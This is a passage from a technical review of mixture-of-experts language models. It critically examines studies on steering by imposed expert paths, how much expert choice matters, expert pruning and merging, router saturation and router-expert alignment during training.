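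The imposed path is a composite, and few religion tokens may follow all of it. On average, 47% of religion tokens went to the same expert in a layer, compared with 19% of generic tokens. If routing in each layer were independent of the others, only about one religion token in 180,000 would match the imposed path in all 16 layers. The real share is probably higher because neighbouring layers are related, but the experiment still does not test the kind of exact path that Ye's team used to group tokens.

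The clearest effect was on format. When the researchers forced colons from type annotations onto the clock-time path in layers 8 to 39, the share of output characters that were digits rose from 8.7% to 79.2%. With the random path, it was 1.8%. The paper emphasises that the clock-time share is 44 times the random-path share, but it is only about 9 times the share without steering, because the random path made digits rarer.

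After "y:", for instance, the model normally wrote a Python list type, but with steering it wrote "188108824081". The path evidently made digits much more likely, but the output is not a clock time, so "clock-time path" describes the tokens used to build the path better than its effect.

Subject matter was harder to steer. The team built a religion path from Chinese words and imposed it on 60 neutral English prompts, such as "Let me tell you about". English religion words became 7.1 times as probable as with the random path, and words on a second list 12.4 times. Because the path was built from Chinese words, the model could not have been just repeating the tokens that defined it. The total probability of the English religion words was still only about 0.0083 per token. Without steering, it was 0.0029 in a later experiment, and if that figure applies here, the increase over normal behaviour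 was closer to threefold.

The generated text changed little. For money, the other concept with a strong effect, probabilities rose to 3.6 times the random level, but money words still made up only about 1% of the text. Athmaram and colleagues suggest that digits persist because each digit makes another more likely, while concept words do not reinforce themselves. They tested this for digits but not for concepts. Steering only the first token raised the digit share from 0.085 to 0.21, and steering the first four raised it to 0.60. A simpler explanation is that even the boosted religion words, at a probability of 0.0083 per token, would start only about once every 120 tokens.

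The team tried steering nine concepts. Steering had strong effects for religion and money, and a weak effect for law that did not extend to a second list of words. It did not work reliably for medicine, nature, food, travel, emotion or time. Neither the rarity of a concept's words nor how distinct they were in embedding space explained the difference.

### Is it the expert or its gate weight?

Adding 8 to a logit does more than select an expert. It multiplies the exponential in the gate-weight formula by $e^8$, or about 3,000. Take the four-expert layer with logits 2.0, 1.5, 1.4 and −1.0, where two experts run. Adding 8 to expert 3 raises its logit to 9.4. It now runs alongside expert 1, with a gate weight of

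$$\frac{e^{9.4}}{e^{9.4}+e^{2.0}} \approx 0.999$$

Expert 1 still runs, but its output has little weight. Without steering, the top-1 expert in Qwen3-30B-A3B has a gate weight of about 0.42. Steering gives the target expert about 0.96, leaving 0.04 for the other seven combined. The effect could therefore come from the target's identity, its unusually high weight, or the other experts' near-zero weights.

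The weight matters. In the clock-time experiment, a boost of 6 already made the target the top expert in every steered layer. Raising the boost to 8 did not change the top expert in any layer, but the probability of clock-time tokens rose from 0.139 to 0.457.

The random path partly addresses this problem, because its experts receive the same boost and silence the others too. But a random expert might have little effect because the model rarely uses it or its outputs are small. Athmaram's team therefore also compared the religion experts with experts matched for frequency of use or output size. Religion words were 3.7 times as probable with the religion experts as with the frequency-matched ones, and 6.6 times as probable as with the size-matched ones.

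They also forced either a religion expert or a random one into the selected set at various weights. At a nominal weight of 0.42, the religion experts raised the probability of religion words to 3.45 times its unsteered level, while the random experts left it unchanged or lowered it. At 0.125, an equal share among eight experts, the religion experts had no detectable effect.

These controls make it likely that the religion experts themselves push the model towards religion words. The evidence is weaker at realistic weights. Because the layer rescales its weights after the intervention, the nominal 0.42 became 0.55, above what a top-1 expert usually gets. The effect on the second list of words was also uncertain, with an interval from 0.76 to 5.52 times the unsteered level. The matched controls covered only religion.

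None of the controls tests whether the experts need to act as a path. Steering each of two separate eight-layer windows in the middle of the network made religion words 3.5 and 8.4 times as probable as steering random experts did. If the two effects were independent and multiplied, steering both windows would give a factor of about 29. In another comparison, steering the whole middle band gave factors of 17 to 28. The experiments differ, so the match is only suggestive, but separate contributions from many experts could explain the results as well as a meaningful sequence could.

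The intervention also can't show that a model relies on these experts when it routes freely. Removing one target expert that the router had selected on its own, in one layer, did not reliably hurt prediction of the concept's words more than removing a matched expert did, and the team did not test removing a whole path.

### Other models

The religion effect was much weaker in the three other models that Athmaram and colleagues tested.

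| Model | Experts run per token | Concepts with their own path | Probability of religion words, target path ÷ random path |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 8 of 128 | 6 of 6 | 7.1 |
| Qwen1.5-MoE | 4 of 60 | 3 of 6 | 3.2 |
| OLMoE-1B-7B | 8 of 64 | 6 of 6 | 1.3 |
| DeepSeek-V2-Lite | 6 of 64 | 5 of 6 | 0.2 |

The paper concludes that the effect of steering depends on whether a concept has its own path, but its figures don't support this well. In OLMoE, every concept had its own path, yet steering had barely any effect. Steering had a stronger effect in Qwen1.5-MoE, which had the fewest separate paths.

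Part of OLMoE's result arises because the model does not rescale its gate weights to sum to one. The boost therefore raised the selected experts' total weight from about 0.4 to 0.98, making the layer's output abnormally large. When the team kept the total at its usual level, the clock-time path raised the digit share from 0.043 to 0.281, but only 4 of 40 outputs began with a valid time. Religion words still did not rise above their unsteered level.

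### What a path leaves out

Longer paths are more specific, but fewer tokens follow each one. In Gu's 24-layer model, 7.18 million tokens followed 6,263,708 different top-1 paths. At least 74% of the tokens therefore followed a path that no other token in the sample did, and a researcher can't interpret such a path by asking what its tokens have in common. Any 7 million tokens would occupy a tiny fraction of the roughly $10^{29}$ possible paths, so the small fraction Gu and colleagues report is not by itself evidence that tokens cluster, as they describe.

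One way around this is to use shorter paths, such as Ye's, which cover nine layers. Another is to count near matches. *Grokking in LLM Pretraining?* (2025) compares pathways by edit distance, the smallest number of insertions, deletions and substitutions that turns one sequence into the other. Two paths that differ in one layer therefore count as close. But every substitution adds the same amount to the distance, even if the two experts do nearly the same thing.

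Top-1 paths also leave out most of the experts that run. In Qwen3-30B-A3B, the top-1 expert typically has a gate weight of 0.42, so the other seven share more than half the total. *From Observation to Intervention* (2026) found that removing the highest-weight expert from a single layer of OLMoE raised the average loss by only 0.009 to 0.082 nats across the six layers tested. Even the largest increase corresponds to a fall of only about 8% in the probability of the correct token.

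Leaving out the other selected experts seems to make little difference for identifying tokens. When Antoine and colleagues predicted part of speech from top-1 paths instead of all the selected experts, accuracy fell by at most three percentage points in any of their six models. A top-1 path can thus identify a token well even though it leaves out much of the computation. Recording every selected expert would capture more of the computation, but exact matches between paths would be even rarer.

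The tokens that take a path can also be a poor guide to what its experts do. When Athmaram's team imposed the path built from nature words, nature words became less likely than with a random path, and the odds of religion words rose about fivefold. The law path increased the likelihood of religion words about as much as that of law words. These paths may be useful for sorting tokens, but predicting their effect on the output requires examining what their experts write to the residual stream.

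## How much does it matter which experts are chosen?

A trained model predicts most tokens almost equally well with several different sets of experts. On the minority of tokens where its prediction is uncertain, the choice of experts can change the prediction a lot, but in some models the router's choice on these tokens is no better than a typical alternative.

How much the choice of experts matters affects how much of the routing needs explaining. If the router sends a token to expert 12 when expert 40 would have worked equally well, that choice needs no functional explanation and may only reflect load balancing or accidents of training. A choice that changes the model's prediction does need one, because it is part of how the model works.

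### What "it doesn't matter" can mean

The claim that routing doesn't matter can mean that models trained with different routing rules end up equally good. It can also mean that a trained model's output hardly changes when different experts process a token. The strongest version is that experts are interchangeable because they compute nearly the same function. Interchangeable experts would make a model tolerant of changed routing, but a model can be tolerant for other reasons. Equal quality across routing rules implies neither tolerance nor interchangeability.

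Suppose a layer has two experts, runs one per token, and must double a number if the token is a noun and flip its sign if it is a verb. Model A learns to route by word class, so expert 1 doubles and expert 2 flips. Model B uses a fixed rule that sends odd positions to expert 1 and even positions to expert 2, so each expert receives both nouns and verbs and, with enough hidden units, learns both operations. The two models are equally accurate, but sending each token to the other expert changes only model A's output, where a noun's 3 becomes −3 instead of 6.

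### Do different routing schemes work equally well?

*Equifinality in Mixture of Experts* (Ternovtsii and Bilak, 2026) argues that the structure of the routing scheme does not determine how good a language model becomes. Its main models had 76 to 84 million parameters, several hundred times fewer than Qwen3-30B-A3B. Each layer had 1,024 experts with one hidden unit each. The router mapped each token to a point in a 64-dimensional space and chose the experts whose learned positions were closest to it in direction.

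The researchers compared five variants of this design. One ran 12 experts at once, while another ran four experts in each of three rounds, with the experts chosen again after each round. They trained each variant three times on Wikipedia text. All 15 runs reached a perplexity between 33.93 and 34.72 (perplexity is the exponential of the average loss, so lower is better). A statistical test confirmed that the perplexities of every pair of variants were within about one point of each other.

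These variants are closely related, and more different schemes did not perform equivalently. A standard linear router reached 32.76, but it had five times as many routing parameters. When the researchers gave their own router a similar number of parameters, it reached 33.14. Fixed random expert positions gave 35.03 and a fixed rule based on token position gave 36.04, with one run each.

A more basic problem is that routing barely helped these models. A dense model with 12 hidden units per layer, as many as the mixtures ran per token, reached 34.49, in the middle of the five variants. Choosing 12 units out of 1,024 for each token was therefore about as good as using the same 12 for every token. More units could have helped, since a dense model with 1,120 of them reached 29.36. If choosing units for each token brings almost no benefit, different ways of choosing them will score about the same.

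Ternovtsii and Bilak reject the idea that their experts were too weak to matter, because setting all the experts' outputs to zero raised perplexity from 33.9 to 494.5. This shows that the model depends on its experts, but it doesn't show that the choice of experts matters.

Changing the routing in the trained models also did more harm than one might expect from the variants' equal scores. When the researchers made the three-round variant's router keep its first-round scores for all three rounds, perplexity rose from 34.62 to 37.26, an increase more than three times the spread among the five variants. Since the router already chose nearly the same experts in each round, much of the damage may have come from the frozen gate weights. Individual experts mattered too. *Geometric Routing Enables Causal Expert Control in Mixture of Experts* (Ternovtsii and Bilak, 2026) reports that suppressing one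 expert in these models cut the probability of time words by about a third.

Some evidence suggests that the division of labour is partly arbitrary. For each expert, the researchers listed the 20 words it promoted most, then looked for the most similar list among the experts of a second training run. The best matches shared only about five words on average. If words were drawn evenly from the vocabulary, the best of 1,024 random matches would usually share one word, so the observed overlap would be about five times the random level. The paper gives a figure of roughly 500 times because it compares the best matches with an average random pair.

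### Running other experts on the same token

Yoon and colleagues tested tolerance directly in four larger models with a method they call counterfactual routing analysis:

1. They collected solutions to hard maths problems that the model had written itself and that reached the right answer.
2. At one token and one layer, they took the 32 experts with the highest logits, added random noise to these logits and selected the new top $k$. They repeated this 32 times.
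3. They ran each of these sets in place of the router's choice, with recomputed gate weights and all the model's parameters unchanged.
4. They recorded the probability of the token that came next in the solution.

The sampling favours experts that the router already ranks highly, so the experiment tests variations on the router's choice rather than arbitrary experts. For example, in the four-expert layer with logits 2.0, 1.5, 1.4 and −1.0, the sampling would return the original pair 40% of the time.

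In the final layer of Qwen3-30B-A3B, the choice of experts hardly mattered for most tokens. For 79% of tokens, the alternative expert sets gave the next token an average probability above 90%. The router's set averaged 99.6% on these tokens, and the best of the 33 sets averaged 99.8%.

The table covers tokens to which the alternatives gave an average probability of 50% or less. If the 33 sets were ranked at random, the router's set would come first 3% of the time and in the top ten 30% of the time.

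| Model (final layer) | Share of tokens | Next-token probability, router's set | Next-token probability, best set | Router's set came first | Router's set in top ten |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 6.9% | 40.2% | 60.6% | 0.8% | 36.7% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 12.8% | 26.2% | 38.1% | 1.8% | 44.8% |
| DeepSeek-V2-Lite | 11.9% | 42.6% | 67.5% | 0.6% | 26.2% |
| OLMoE-1B-7B | 14.8% | 57.3% | 78.1% | 6.4% | 59.0% |

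The choice of experts clearly matters on these tokens. In Qwen3, the gap was 11 points in the first layer, 13 in the middle layer and 20 in the last.

Yoon and colleagues conclude that the router is uninformative on difficult tokens. That doesn't fit OLMoE, where the router's set of experts averaged 57.3% on tokens for which the alternatives averaged at most 50%. The claim is more plausible for Qwen3, where the router's set did about as well as the average alternative.

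The gap to the best set is weaker evidence that the router made a mistake, because the researchers identified the best set using the next token, and a router has to choose without access to that token. The best of 33 draws from a normal distribution lies about 2.1 standard deviations above the mean, so we would expect Qwen3's 20-point gap if the sets varied around the router's with a standard deviation of ten points. The router's set would also rarely come first, because the samples scatter on both sides of it. The next token also may not have been the only good continuation, and the researchers acknowledge that some of these tokens may have been lucky samples.

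### What training tells the router

Even so, there is a good reason to expect routers to miss some better choices. When the gate weights are computed from the selected experts' logits alone, a small change in the logit of a selected expert $j$ changes the layer's output at the rate

$$\frac{\partial y}{\partial s_j} = g_j\,\bigl(E_j(x) - y\bigr)$$

The rate is zero for an expert outside the selected set. In the four-expert example, experts 1 to 3 output 1, 0.5 and −2, and the layer outputs 0.811. Raising expert 2's logit changes the layer's output at a rate of 0.378 × (0.5 − 0.811) = −0.118. Running expert 3 in place of expert 2 would change the output to −0.063, but the gradient contains no information about the effect of that swap. In models that normalise over all the experts, the logits of unselected experts do have a nonzero gradient, but it doesn't depend on what those experts would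 have output.

Yoon's team tested whether a router could learn to choose experts better by retraining only the final layer's router on about 2,000 correct solutions. The training taught it to prefer sets of experts that gave the next token a higher probability. After retraining, Qwen3 and gpt-oss-20b were slightly more likely to solve competition problems within a given number of attempts.

This probably didn't come from better choices on difficult tokens. On solutions written by the original model, the average probability that the router's set gave to low-confidence tokens fell from 37.5% to 35.0% after retraining, although the two groups of tokens are not exactly the same. The router's set ranked first 1.9% of the time, up from 0.6% but still below chance.

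### Is the top expert enough?

A model might tolerate a different set of experts partly because most experts in the set have little influence. In *MoE Lens*, Chaudhari, Gulati and colleagues (2026) studied DeepSeekMoE, which runs two shared experts and six of 64 routed experts. They compared the residual stream after adding only the highest-weighted routed expert's output with the stream after adding the outputs of all six. The cosine similarity reached 0.95 in some layers, and they concluded that one expert closely approximates the whole group.

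The cosine similarity is hard to interpret because both vectors contain the same residual stream. Suppose the stream is (10, 0), the top expert alone adds (0, 1), and all six together add (0, −1). The additions are opposites, but the resulting vectors have a similarity of 0.98.

The paper's perplexity result is better evidence. Running one routed expert instead of six raised perplexity by only about 5%. However, the published curves show log perplexity. If the 5% refers to that, perplexity itself would rise by about 10% when the loss is 2 nats. Either way, the model performs fairly well without five of its six selected experts, but this doesn't mean that another expert could replace the top one.

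Hu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *What Gets Activated*, looked for "driver experts", their term for experts with an unusually strong influence. They changed the routing logits by one unit and measured how much the model's output probabilities shifted. By the formula above, experts score higher on this test if they have a high gate weight and an output unlike the rest of the mixture.

The team then multiplied the driver experts' logits by a factor below 1, such as 0.8. On grade-school maths problems, accuracy fell from 80.1% to 75.2% in Mixtral-8x7B, from 84.6% to 75.8% in DeepSeekMoE and from 81.2% to 75.0% in Qwen1.5-MoE. On MMLU, accuracy fell by one point or less in each model.

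These results show that some tasks are sensitive to the weights of certain experts, as the experiments with imposed expert paths also suggested. They don't show that driver experts have a special function, because the paper doesn't compare them with other experts of similar weight. Multiplying a negative logit by 0.8 raises it, so the intervention may have strengthened some experts that it was meant to weaken. The results for strengthening experts are even less reliable. On maths, the paper gives identical figures for driver experts and domain-specialised experts in all three models, which is probably a copying error.

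### Deleting half the experts

*REAP the Experts* (Lasby, Lazarevich and colleagues, 2025) changed which experts the router could choose throughout the network by permanently deleting some of them. Its method, REAP, scores each expert by its average contribution $g_j(x)\,\lVert E_j(x)\rVert$ over the tokens routed to it, and deletes the lowest-scoring experts in each layer. Deleting an expert also removes its row from the router, which then picks the same number of experts as before from those that remain (*Prune, Don't Merge*, 2026).

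The table shows accuracy after deleting half the experts without retraining. For comparison, Lasby's team also deleted the experts the router selected least often.

| Model | Test | Original | REAP | Least-used deleted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Coder-480B | Coding | 63.6% | 61.9% | 1.0% |
| Qwen3-Coder-480B | Multiple choice | 75.0% | 69.2% | 50.6% |
| Kimi-K2 | Coding | 63.1% | 62.4% | 5.6% |
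| Kimi-K2 | Multiple choice | 78.0% | 64.3% | 43.9% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | Coding | 55.8% | 54.1% | 45.2% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | Multiple choice | 72.1% | 50.3% | 48.3% |

The coding results are strong evidence of tolerance, and they come from much larger models than most routing research uses. But they are also evidence against interchangeability. If any expert could do another's job, it would make little difference which half the researchers deleted, but deleting the least-used half nearly destroyed the two large models' ability to code. Scoring the experts on general web text instead of code also made coding accuracy collapse, in some models to zero.

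A model can survive the loss of an expert even if its replacement does something completely different. When expert $i$ replaces expert $j$, the main error is the difference between their weighted outputs, which is at most

$$g_j(x)\,\bigl(\lVert E_j(x)\rVert + \lVert E_i(x)\rVert\bigr)$$

The change in output is small whenever $g_j$ is small, however much the two experts' outputs differ. In the four-expert example, replacing expert 2 with expert 3 changed the output from 0.811 to −0.063. If expert 1's logit were 5 instead of 2, the same replacement would only change the output from 0.985 to 0.920, even though experts 2 and 3 still output 0.5 and −2.

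Merging experts tests more directly whether they are interchangeable, since averaging two experts should do little harm if they compute the same function. Lasby and colleagues used two existing methods to merge groups of similar experts in Qwen3-30B-A3B, halving the number of experts. Coding accuracy dropped to 36–40%, compared with 54% after REAP, although one merging method did better than REAP on multiple-choice questions.

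Averaging weights can also fail when two experts compute the same thing but have their hidden units in a different order. One of the methods reorders the units before averaging, and it still reached only 40% on coding. Together with the deletion results, this makes it unlikely that experts in these models are broadly interchangeable. A researcher explaining a single prediction can often leave out an expert with a low gate weight, but should not assume that another expert would have done the same job.

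## When does routing take shape during training, and does it settle?

Much of the routing in OLMoE-1B-7B was in place after about 1% of its training, and other small models show a similar early rise. The neurons inside the experts kept changing for much longer. An early checkpoint therefore indicates fairly well which experts the final model will send a token to, but is a poor guide to what those experts will do with it.

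### How routers and experts shape each other

A router starts with random weights, so its initial routing is arbitrary. Routing becomes systematic through a feedback loop in which each expert learns only from the tokens it receives, and the router learns to favour the experts that do well on those tokens.

In the four-expert layer from earlier sections, experts 1 and 2 run and the layer outputs $y = 0.811$. Suppose the ideal output is $t = 1$ and the loss is $\frac{1}{2}(y - t)^2$. The loss gradient for a selected expert's logit is the rate from the previous section, $g_j\,(E_j(x) - y)$, multiplied by $y - t$, which gives −0.022 for expert 1 and +0.022 for expert 2. Training moves each logit against its gradient, so expert 1 will have a larger gate weight on similar tokens. A larger gate weight also means larger updates to expert 1's own parameters, so it improves faster. Experts 3 and 4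 did not run, so this token does not update their parameters or their rows of the router.

Without load balancing, the same loop can end in collapse, with a few experts receiving most of the tokens. The usual remedy, an auxiliary loss, adds a penalty proportional to

$$N \sum_i f_i P_i$$

where $f_i$ is expert $i$'s share of the assignments in a batch and $P_i$ is its average probability over all tokens. With two experts, shares of 0.75 and 0.25 and probabilities of 0.7 and 0.3 give 1.2, while an even split gives 1. The shares are counts and have no gradient, so the penalty works by lowering the probabilities of busy experts. The alternative, a selection bias, sends no gradient to the router.

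*Routers Learn the Geometry of Their Experts* (Ahrac, Hochwald and Geva, 2026) compared an auxiliary loss with a bias as ways to balance load across experts. The models had about 1 billion parameters and 64 routed experts, and were trained on 50 billion tokens. Averaged over layers, the busiest expert received 53% more tokens than the mean with the auxiliary loss and 8% more with the bias.

### Router saturation

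Router saturation measures how much of the final routing is already in place at an earlier checkpoint. Researchers run the same text through the checkpoint and the final model, calculate the share of selected experts that match for each token, and average the results. Suppose a layer uses two of its four experts for each token, and the final model sends one token to experts 1 and 2 and another to experts 3 and 4. If an earlier checkpoint chose 1 and 3 for the first token and 3 and 4 for the second, the overlaps are 50% and 100%, so saturation is 75%. Choosing $k$ of $N$ experts at random would give an average saturation of $k/N$, which is 50% in this example and 12.5% in OLMoE.

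*OLMoE* introduced the measure in 2024 and applied it at four checkpoints. After 1% of pre-training, saturation had reached about 60% in the most saturated layers. The paper equates this point with 5,000 steps or 20 billion tokens, which is closer to 0.4% of the full run. After 40% of pre-training, saturation had reached about 80%. Later layers settled sooner, and the first layer was much slower than all the others. This is surprising because routers in early layers depend most on the token itself, which seems like the easiest thing to learn. The paper doesn't explain the difference, but notes that DeepSeekMoE has no experts in its first layer because load balancing converged more slowly there.

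Later measurements broadly agree. In *FLAME-MoE* (2025), a set of open models built for research, saturation rose sharply within the first few thousand steps, and most layers passed 70% by the middle of training. *On DeepSeekMoE* (2025) found that routing in models with 158 million and 679 million parameters settled noticeably faster when the router used normalised sigmoid scores instead of a softmax.

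The studies disagree about how quickly the most preferred experts settle. In OLMoE, the top-1 expert settled more slowly than the top eight as a group. In FLAME-MoE, agreement was higher for smaller $k$, even though chance agreement is lower. This matters for reverse engineering because the top expert usually has the largest gate weight. Most late changes involve experts with little influence on the output if FLAME-MoE's pattern is typical, but they often involve the most influential expert if OLMoE's pattern is.

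Saturation also reaches 100% at the final checkpoint by definition, so only its early values are informative. It tracks only the experts' index numbers, so it can't show whether an expert's function changes. Expert 12 could receive the same tokens throughout training but learn to process them differently.

The rule that turns logits into gate weights also affects what a router learns. In *How Sparse Probability Maps Shape Mixture-of-Experts Routing*, Brogueira, Treviso and Couceiro (2026) trained matched models using different rules, with two experts per token. The 1.5-entmax rule gives the second expert a weight of exactly zero when the top two logits differ by at least 2. In the softmax model, 7.8% of the gaps between the top two logits were that large. In the 1-billion-parameter model trained with 1.5-entmax, the logits stayed closer together, and both experts contributed for 99.95% of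 tokens.

### Do routers and experts line up?

Ahrac's team argues that each expert's row of the router becomes aligned with the expert's own weights, because both learn from the same tokens. Let $r_i$ be row $i$ of the router, and let $w$ be the input weights of one hidden unit in expert $i$. Each first affects the computation through its dot product with the token's vector $x$, so their gradients are

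$$\nabla_{r_i}\mathcal{L} = \gamma\,x, \qquad \nabla_{w}\mathcal{L} = \delta\,x$$

where $\gamma$ and $\delta$ are single numbers. With plain gradient descent, both vectors are therefore their starting values plus a weighted sum of the tokens sent to expert $i$.

This makes alignment plausible but doesn't guarantee it. Suppose an expert receives two tokens, (1, 0) and (1, 1). Ignoring starting values, a router row that adds them with weights 1 and 1 becomes (2, 1). A hidden unit that adds them with weights 2 and 1 becomes (3, 1), which points in almost the same direction as the router row, with a cosine similarity of 0.99. A unit with weights 1 and −1 becomes (0, −1), with a similarity of −0.45. Ahrac and colleagues also acknowledge that AdamW, the optimiser they used, changes the direction of updates and removes any guarantee of alignment.

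The measurements provide moderate support. Each expert in these models multiplies the outputs of two input matrices, the gate projection (unrelated to the router's gate weights) and the up projection. On 1,000 Wikipedia titles, selected experts with higher logits tended to respond more strongly in both projections. The table compares selected and unselected experts on the same tokens, in standard deviations.

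| Model | Gate projection | Layers with a positive difference | Up projection | Layers with a positive difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMoE-1B-7B | +0.47 | 16 of 16 | +0.29 | 16 of 16 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | +0.17 | 48 of 48 | −0.01 | 13 of 48 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | +0.01 | 22 of 40 | +0.28 | 39 of 40 |

In each of the two larger models, the effect is close to zero for one of the projections.

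The team tested whether experts use the direction that the router reads by removing it from the inputs to OLMoE's selected experts, one layer at a time, while holding the routing fixed. In 15 of 16 layers, this raised the loss 1.6 to 54 times as much as the median for 32 other directions taken from the experts' weights. The router's direction was the most damaging one to remove in only one layer, though it usually ranked in the top five. Experts therefore use some of the information that got them selected, but they often depend more on other directions.

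The correlation between logits and expert responses was already present in OLMoE at 5,000 steps. It weakened after 20,000 steps but stayed positive. In Ahrac's own model, the correlation also rose early and declined later.

The team then replaced the learned router with a running average of the vectors each expert had received, and sent each token to the experts whose averages were most similar to its vector. Perplexity rose by only 2.6%, from 15.01 to 15.40, and the loss on the rarest tokens rose most. They infer that tracking these averages is a substantial part of what a router learns. But quite different routing schemes can produce equally good models, so similar perplexity is weak evidence that two routers work alike. Comparing which experts the two routers choose within one model would be a better test.

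### Does load balancing break the alignment?

Ahrac and colleagues argue that balancing expert load with an auxiliary loss makes the router less able to tell experts apart. They say the loss updates every expert's router row with every token's direction, which makes the rows more alike. The average cosine similarity between different experts' rows was 0.57 to 0.63 with the auxiliary loss, depending on the layer, and 0.13 to 0.32 when a bias was used to balance load instead.

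Router rows can become more similar without changing the routing. For example, the rows (1, 0) and (0, 1) have a cosine similarity of 0, but adding (1, 1) to both gives (2, 1) and (1, 2), which have a similarity of 0.8. The difference between the two logits is $x_1 - x_2$ in both cases, so a softmax router makes the same choices with the same gate weights. Such a shared component also fits the argument by Xi Wang and colleagues that balancing makes whatever all tokens have in common shift every logit equally.

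The balancing loss may not be the cause. Adding the same number to every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged, so for each token the loss's gradients on the $N$ logits sum to zero. The loss therefore can't push all the rows the same way under plain gradient descent, although AdamW may break this cancellation. The run with the auxiliary loss also included a router z-loss, which penalises the square of $\log \sum_i e^{s_i}$. With 64 logits at zero, that logarithm is 4.16, and the penalty pushes every logit down, which would give all the rows a shared component. Training with each loss separately would show which one is responsible.

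OLMoE also does not fit the claim well, because it was the clearest example of alignment among the three released models even though its developers trained it with both losses.

"Collapse" can therefore mean two things. *Eigenvectors of Experts are Training-free Non-collapsing Routers* (Do, Le and Tran, 2026) reports router collapse in all ten released models it examined, including gpt-oss-120b. In the paper's theory, a router has collapsed when different experts' logits are strongly correlated. A shift common to all the logits would produce that correlation even if every expert received the same number of tokens.

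### Steady experts, changing neurons

Zhou, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Mixture-of-Experts Language Models Beyond Expert Boundaries*, looked inside the experts during training. They scored each neuron by the size of its contribution to the layer's output over a set of texts:

$$I = \sqrt{\sum_t \left(g(t)\,a(t)\right)^2}\;\lVert w_{\text{out}} \rVert$$

Here $g(t)$ is the expert's gate weight for token $t$, $a(t)$ is the neuron's activation and $w_{\text{out}}$ is its output direction. An expert's score is the sum of its neurons' scores.

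The median rank correlation between neighbouring OLMoE checkpoints was 0.99 for experts and 0.94 for neurons. The small changes added up, and the neuron correlation between the first and last checkpoints was only 0.34. OpenMoE, an older open model, showed the same pattern. Its correlations between neighbouring checkpoints were 0.92 for experts and 0.84 for neurons, and its neuron correlation between the first and last checkpoints was 0.45.

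Expert scores are steadier than neuron scores partly because each expert score is the sum of 1,024 neuron scores, so increases in some neurons can offset decreases in others. But the neuron changes were not just noise. Among the largest 1% of changes in OLMoE, 89% went in the same direction on a second set of texts, compared with about half expected by chance.

Zhou's team also found 240 transitions in OLMoE in which neuron rankings changed a lot while at most 5% of the routing load moved between experts. On a second set of texts, 209 of these met both conditions again. They conclude that neurons reorganise even when routing barely changes. However, load measures only how many tokens each expert receives, so it would stay the same if two equally busy experts exchanged all their tokens. Measuring saturation over the same transitions would show whether this happened.

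After 20 billion tokens, the most important neurons for a domain such as medicine already overlapped far more between two samples from that domain than between domains, and this remained true later in training. An early checkpoint can therefore show that domains use different neurons, but not which neurons they will use in the end.

### OLMoE against a dense model

Dense models also change during training, so the useful comparison is whether experts settle faster. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Deconstructing Pre-training*, compared OLMoE-1B-7B with the dense OLMo-7B on 906 simple facts and associations, such as the capital of a country. Their measure, Gated-LPI, adds one neuron's gated output to the residual stream and records the change in the log-probability of the correct answer:

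$$I(v) = \log p(w \mid x + \text{output}_v) - \log p(w \mid x)$$

If a neuron raises the probability of "France" from 0.10 to 0.12, its score is $\ln 1.2 = 0.18$. The researchers also applied the measure to attention, treating each output direction of a head as a neuron.

| Measure | OLMoE-1B-7B | OLMo-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Top 1% of feed-forward neurons, overlap with previous checkpoint, at 70,000 steps | 27% | 10% |
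| The same, at the last checkpoint | 44% | 5% |
| Top 1% of attention neurons, overlap at the last checkpoint | 58% | 15% |
| Average correlation of feed-forward layers' importance between checkpoints | 0.97 | 0.54 |
| Fall in correct answers after removing the top 1% of feed-forward neurons | 35% | 96% |
| Fall in correct answers after removing the top ten attention heads | 9% | 50% |

Overlap here is the number of neurons in both sets divided by the number in at least one. In OLMoE, the relative importance of whole layers stabilized within the first 100,000 steps, about 8% of the run. In OLMo, the importance of both layers and neurons was still changing at the end of the period studied.

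Bo Wang and colleagues take this as evidence that sparsity itself produces a stable core of neurons and spreads knowledge more widely. That is doubtful, because OLMoE's attention neurons were also far more stable, even though both models run attention on every token. Sparse experts might have stabilised attention indirectly, but differences in training could have stabilised both components. OLMoE's training data contained more code and mathematics, and its developers used a different optimiser setting. OLMoE also trained for twice as many steps, but this can't explain everything, because its feed-forward neurons were already about four times as stable when the two models had trained for equally long.

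The neuron percentages also mean different things in the two models. OLMoE runs an eighth of its expert neurons on each token, so 1% of all its expert neurons equals 8% of the number that run. This helps explain why the top 1% accounted for 49% of the increases in importance in OLMoE and 26% in OLMo. It explains much less of the stability, because top neurons drawn at random from the same eighth of the network each time would overlap by about 4%, far below the observed 44%.

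The attention ablation is harder to dismiss because OLMoE lost a larger share of its heads than OLMo and still did better. Ten heads are 4% of OLMoE's total and 1% of OLMo's.

These findings seem to conflict with Zhou's, since one team describes OLMoE as stable and the other as changing, but the teams mostly differ in the scale they examine and the comparisons they make. Layers and whole experts settled early, and the top neurons were stable compared with OLMo's. But in Bo Wang's own figures, the overlap between top sets dropped to 17% at 200,000 steps, so about 70% of the top neurons had been replaced since the previous checkpoint.

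### What theory can prove

*A theoretical model for task routing in mixture-of-expert transformers* constructs a model by hand and proves a theorem about what a router can do, but the theorem doesn't show what training will produce. It assumes a finite vocabulary and a fixed list of sentence templates, each with one slot for a subject and one for an answer. Each task has some of the templates and a small dictionary of subject-answer pairs, such as (Paris, France) and (Madrid, Spain) for "X is in Y".

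Under these assumptions, a one-layer transformer with two attention heads and one expert per task can send each sentence to its task's expert and put nearly all the probability on valid next words. If templates have at most $L$ words, the number of neurons an expert needs is at most $L$ times the number of templates in its task, plus an upper bound on the size of its dictionary. With $L = 6$, two templates and a bound of 100 facts, 112 neurons are enough.

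The routing can work only where the words so far identify the task, and an opening word like "The" often doesn't. The paper also proves that a dense model can solve each task with a circuit of the same maximum size, so the theorem doesn't show that the mixture stores tasks more compactly. The mixture differs in having a router that selects the circuit. In the paper's experiments on synthetic facts, experts matched tasks much more clearly when the training loss explicitly rewarded this than under standard losses.

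Earlier theoretical work by Dikkala and colleagues (2023), which the paper cites, showed that a router can learn the clusters in data drawn from a mixture of Gaussian distributions. Their model had no attention, and its inputs were far simpler than text.

### Do expert labels survive further training?

After pre-training, developers usually fine-tune a model on example answers and then on human or automated preferences. *OLMoE* found that this barely changed how evenly the model used its experts, even without a balancing loss. The unscaled balancing loss fell from 12.22 to 12.16 on the fine-tuning data and rose from 13.85 to 14.85 on GitHub code. These are totals, so they don't show how many individual tokens changed experts.

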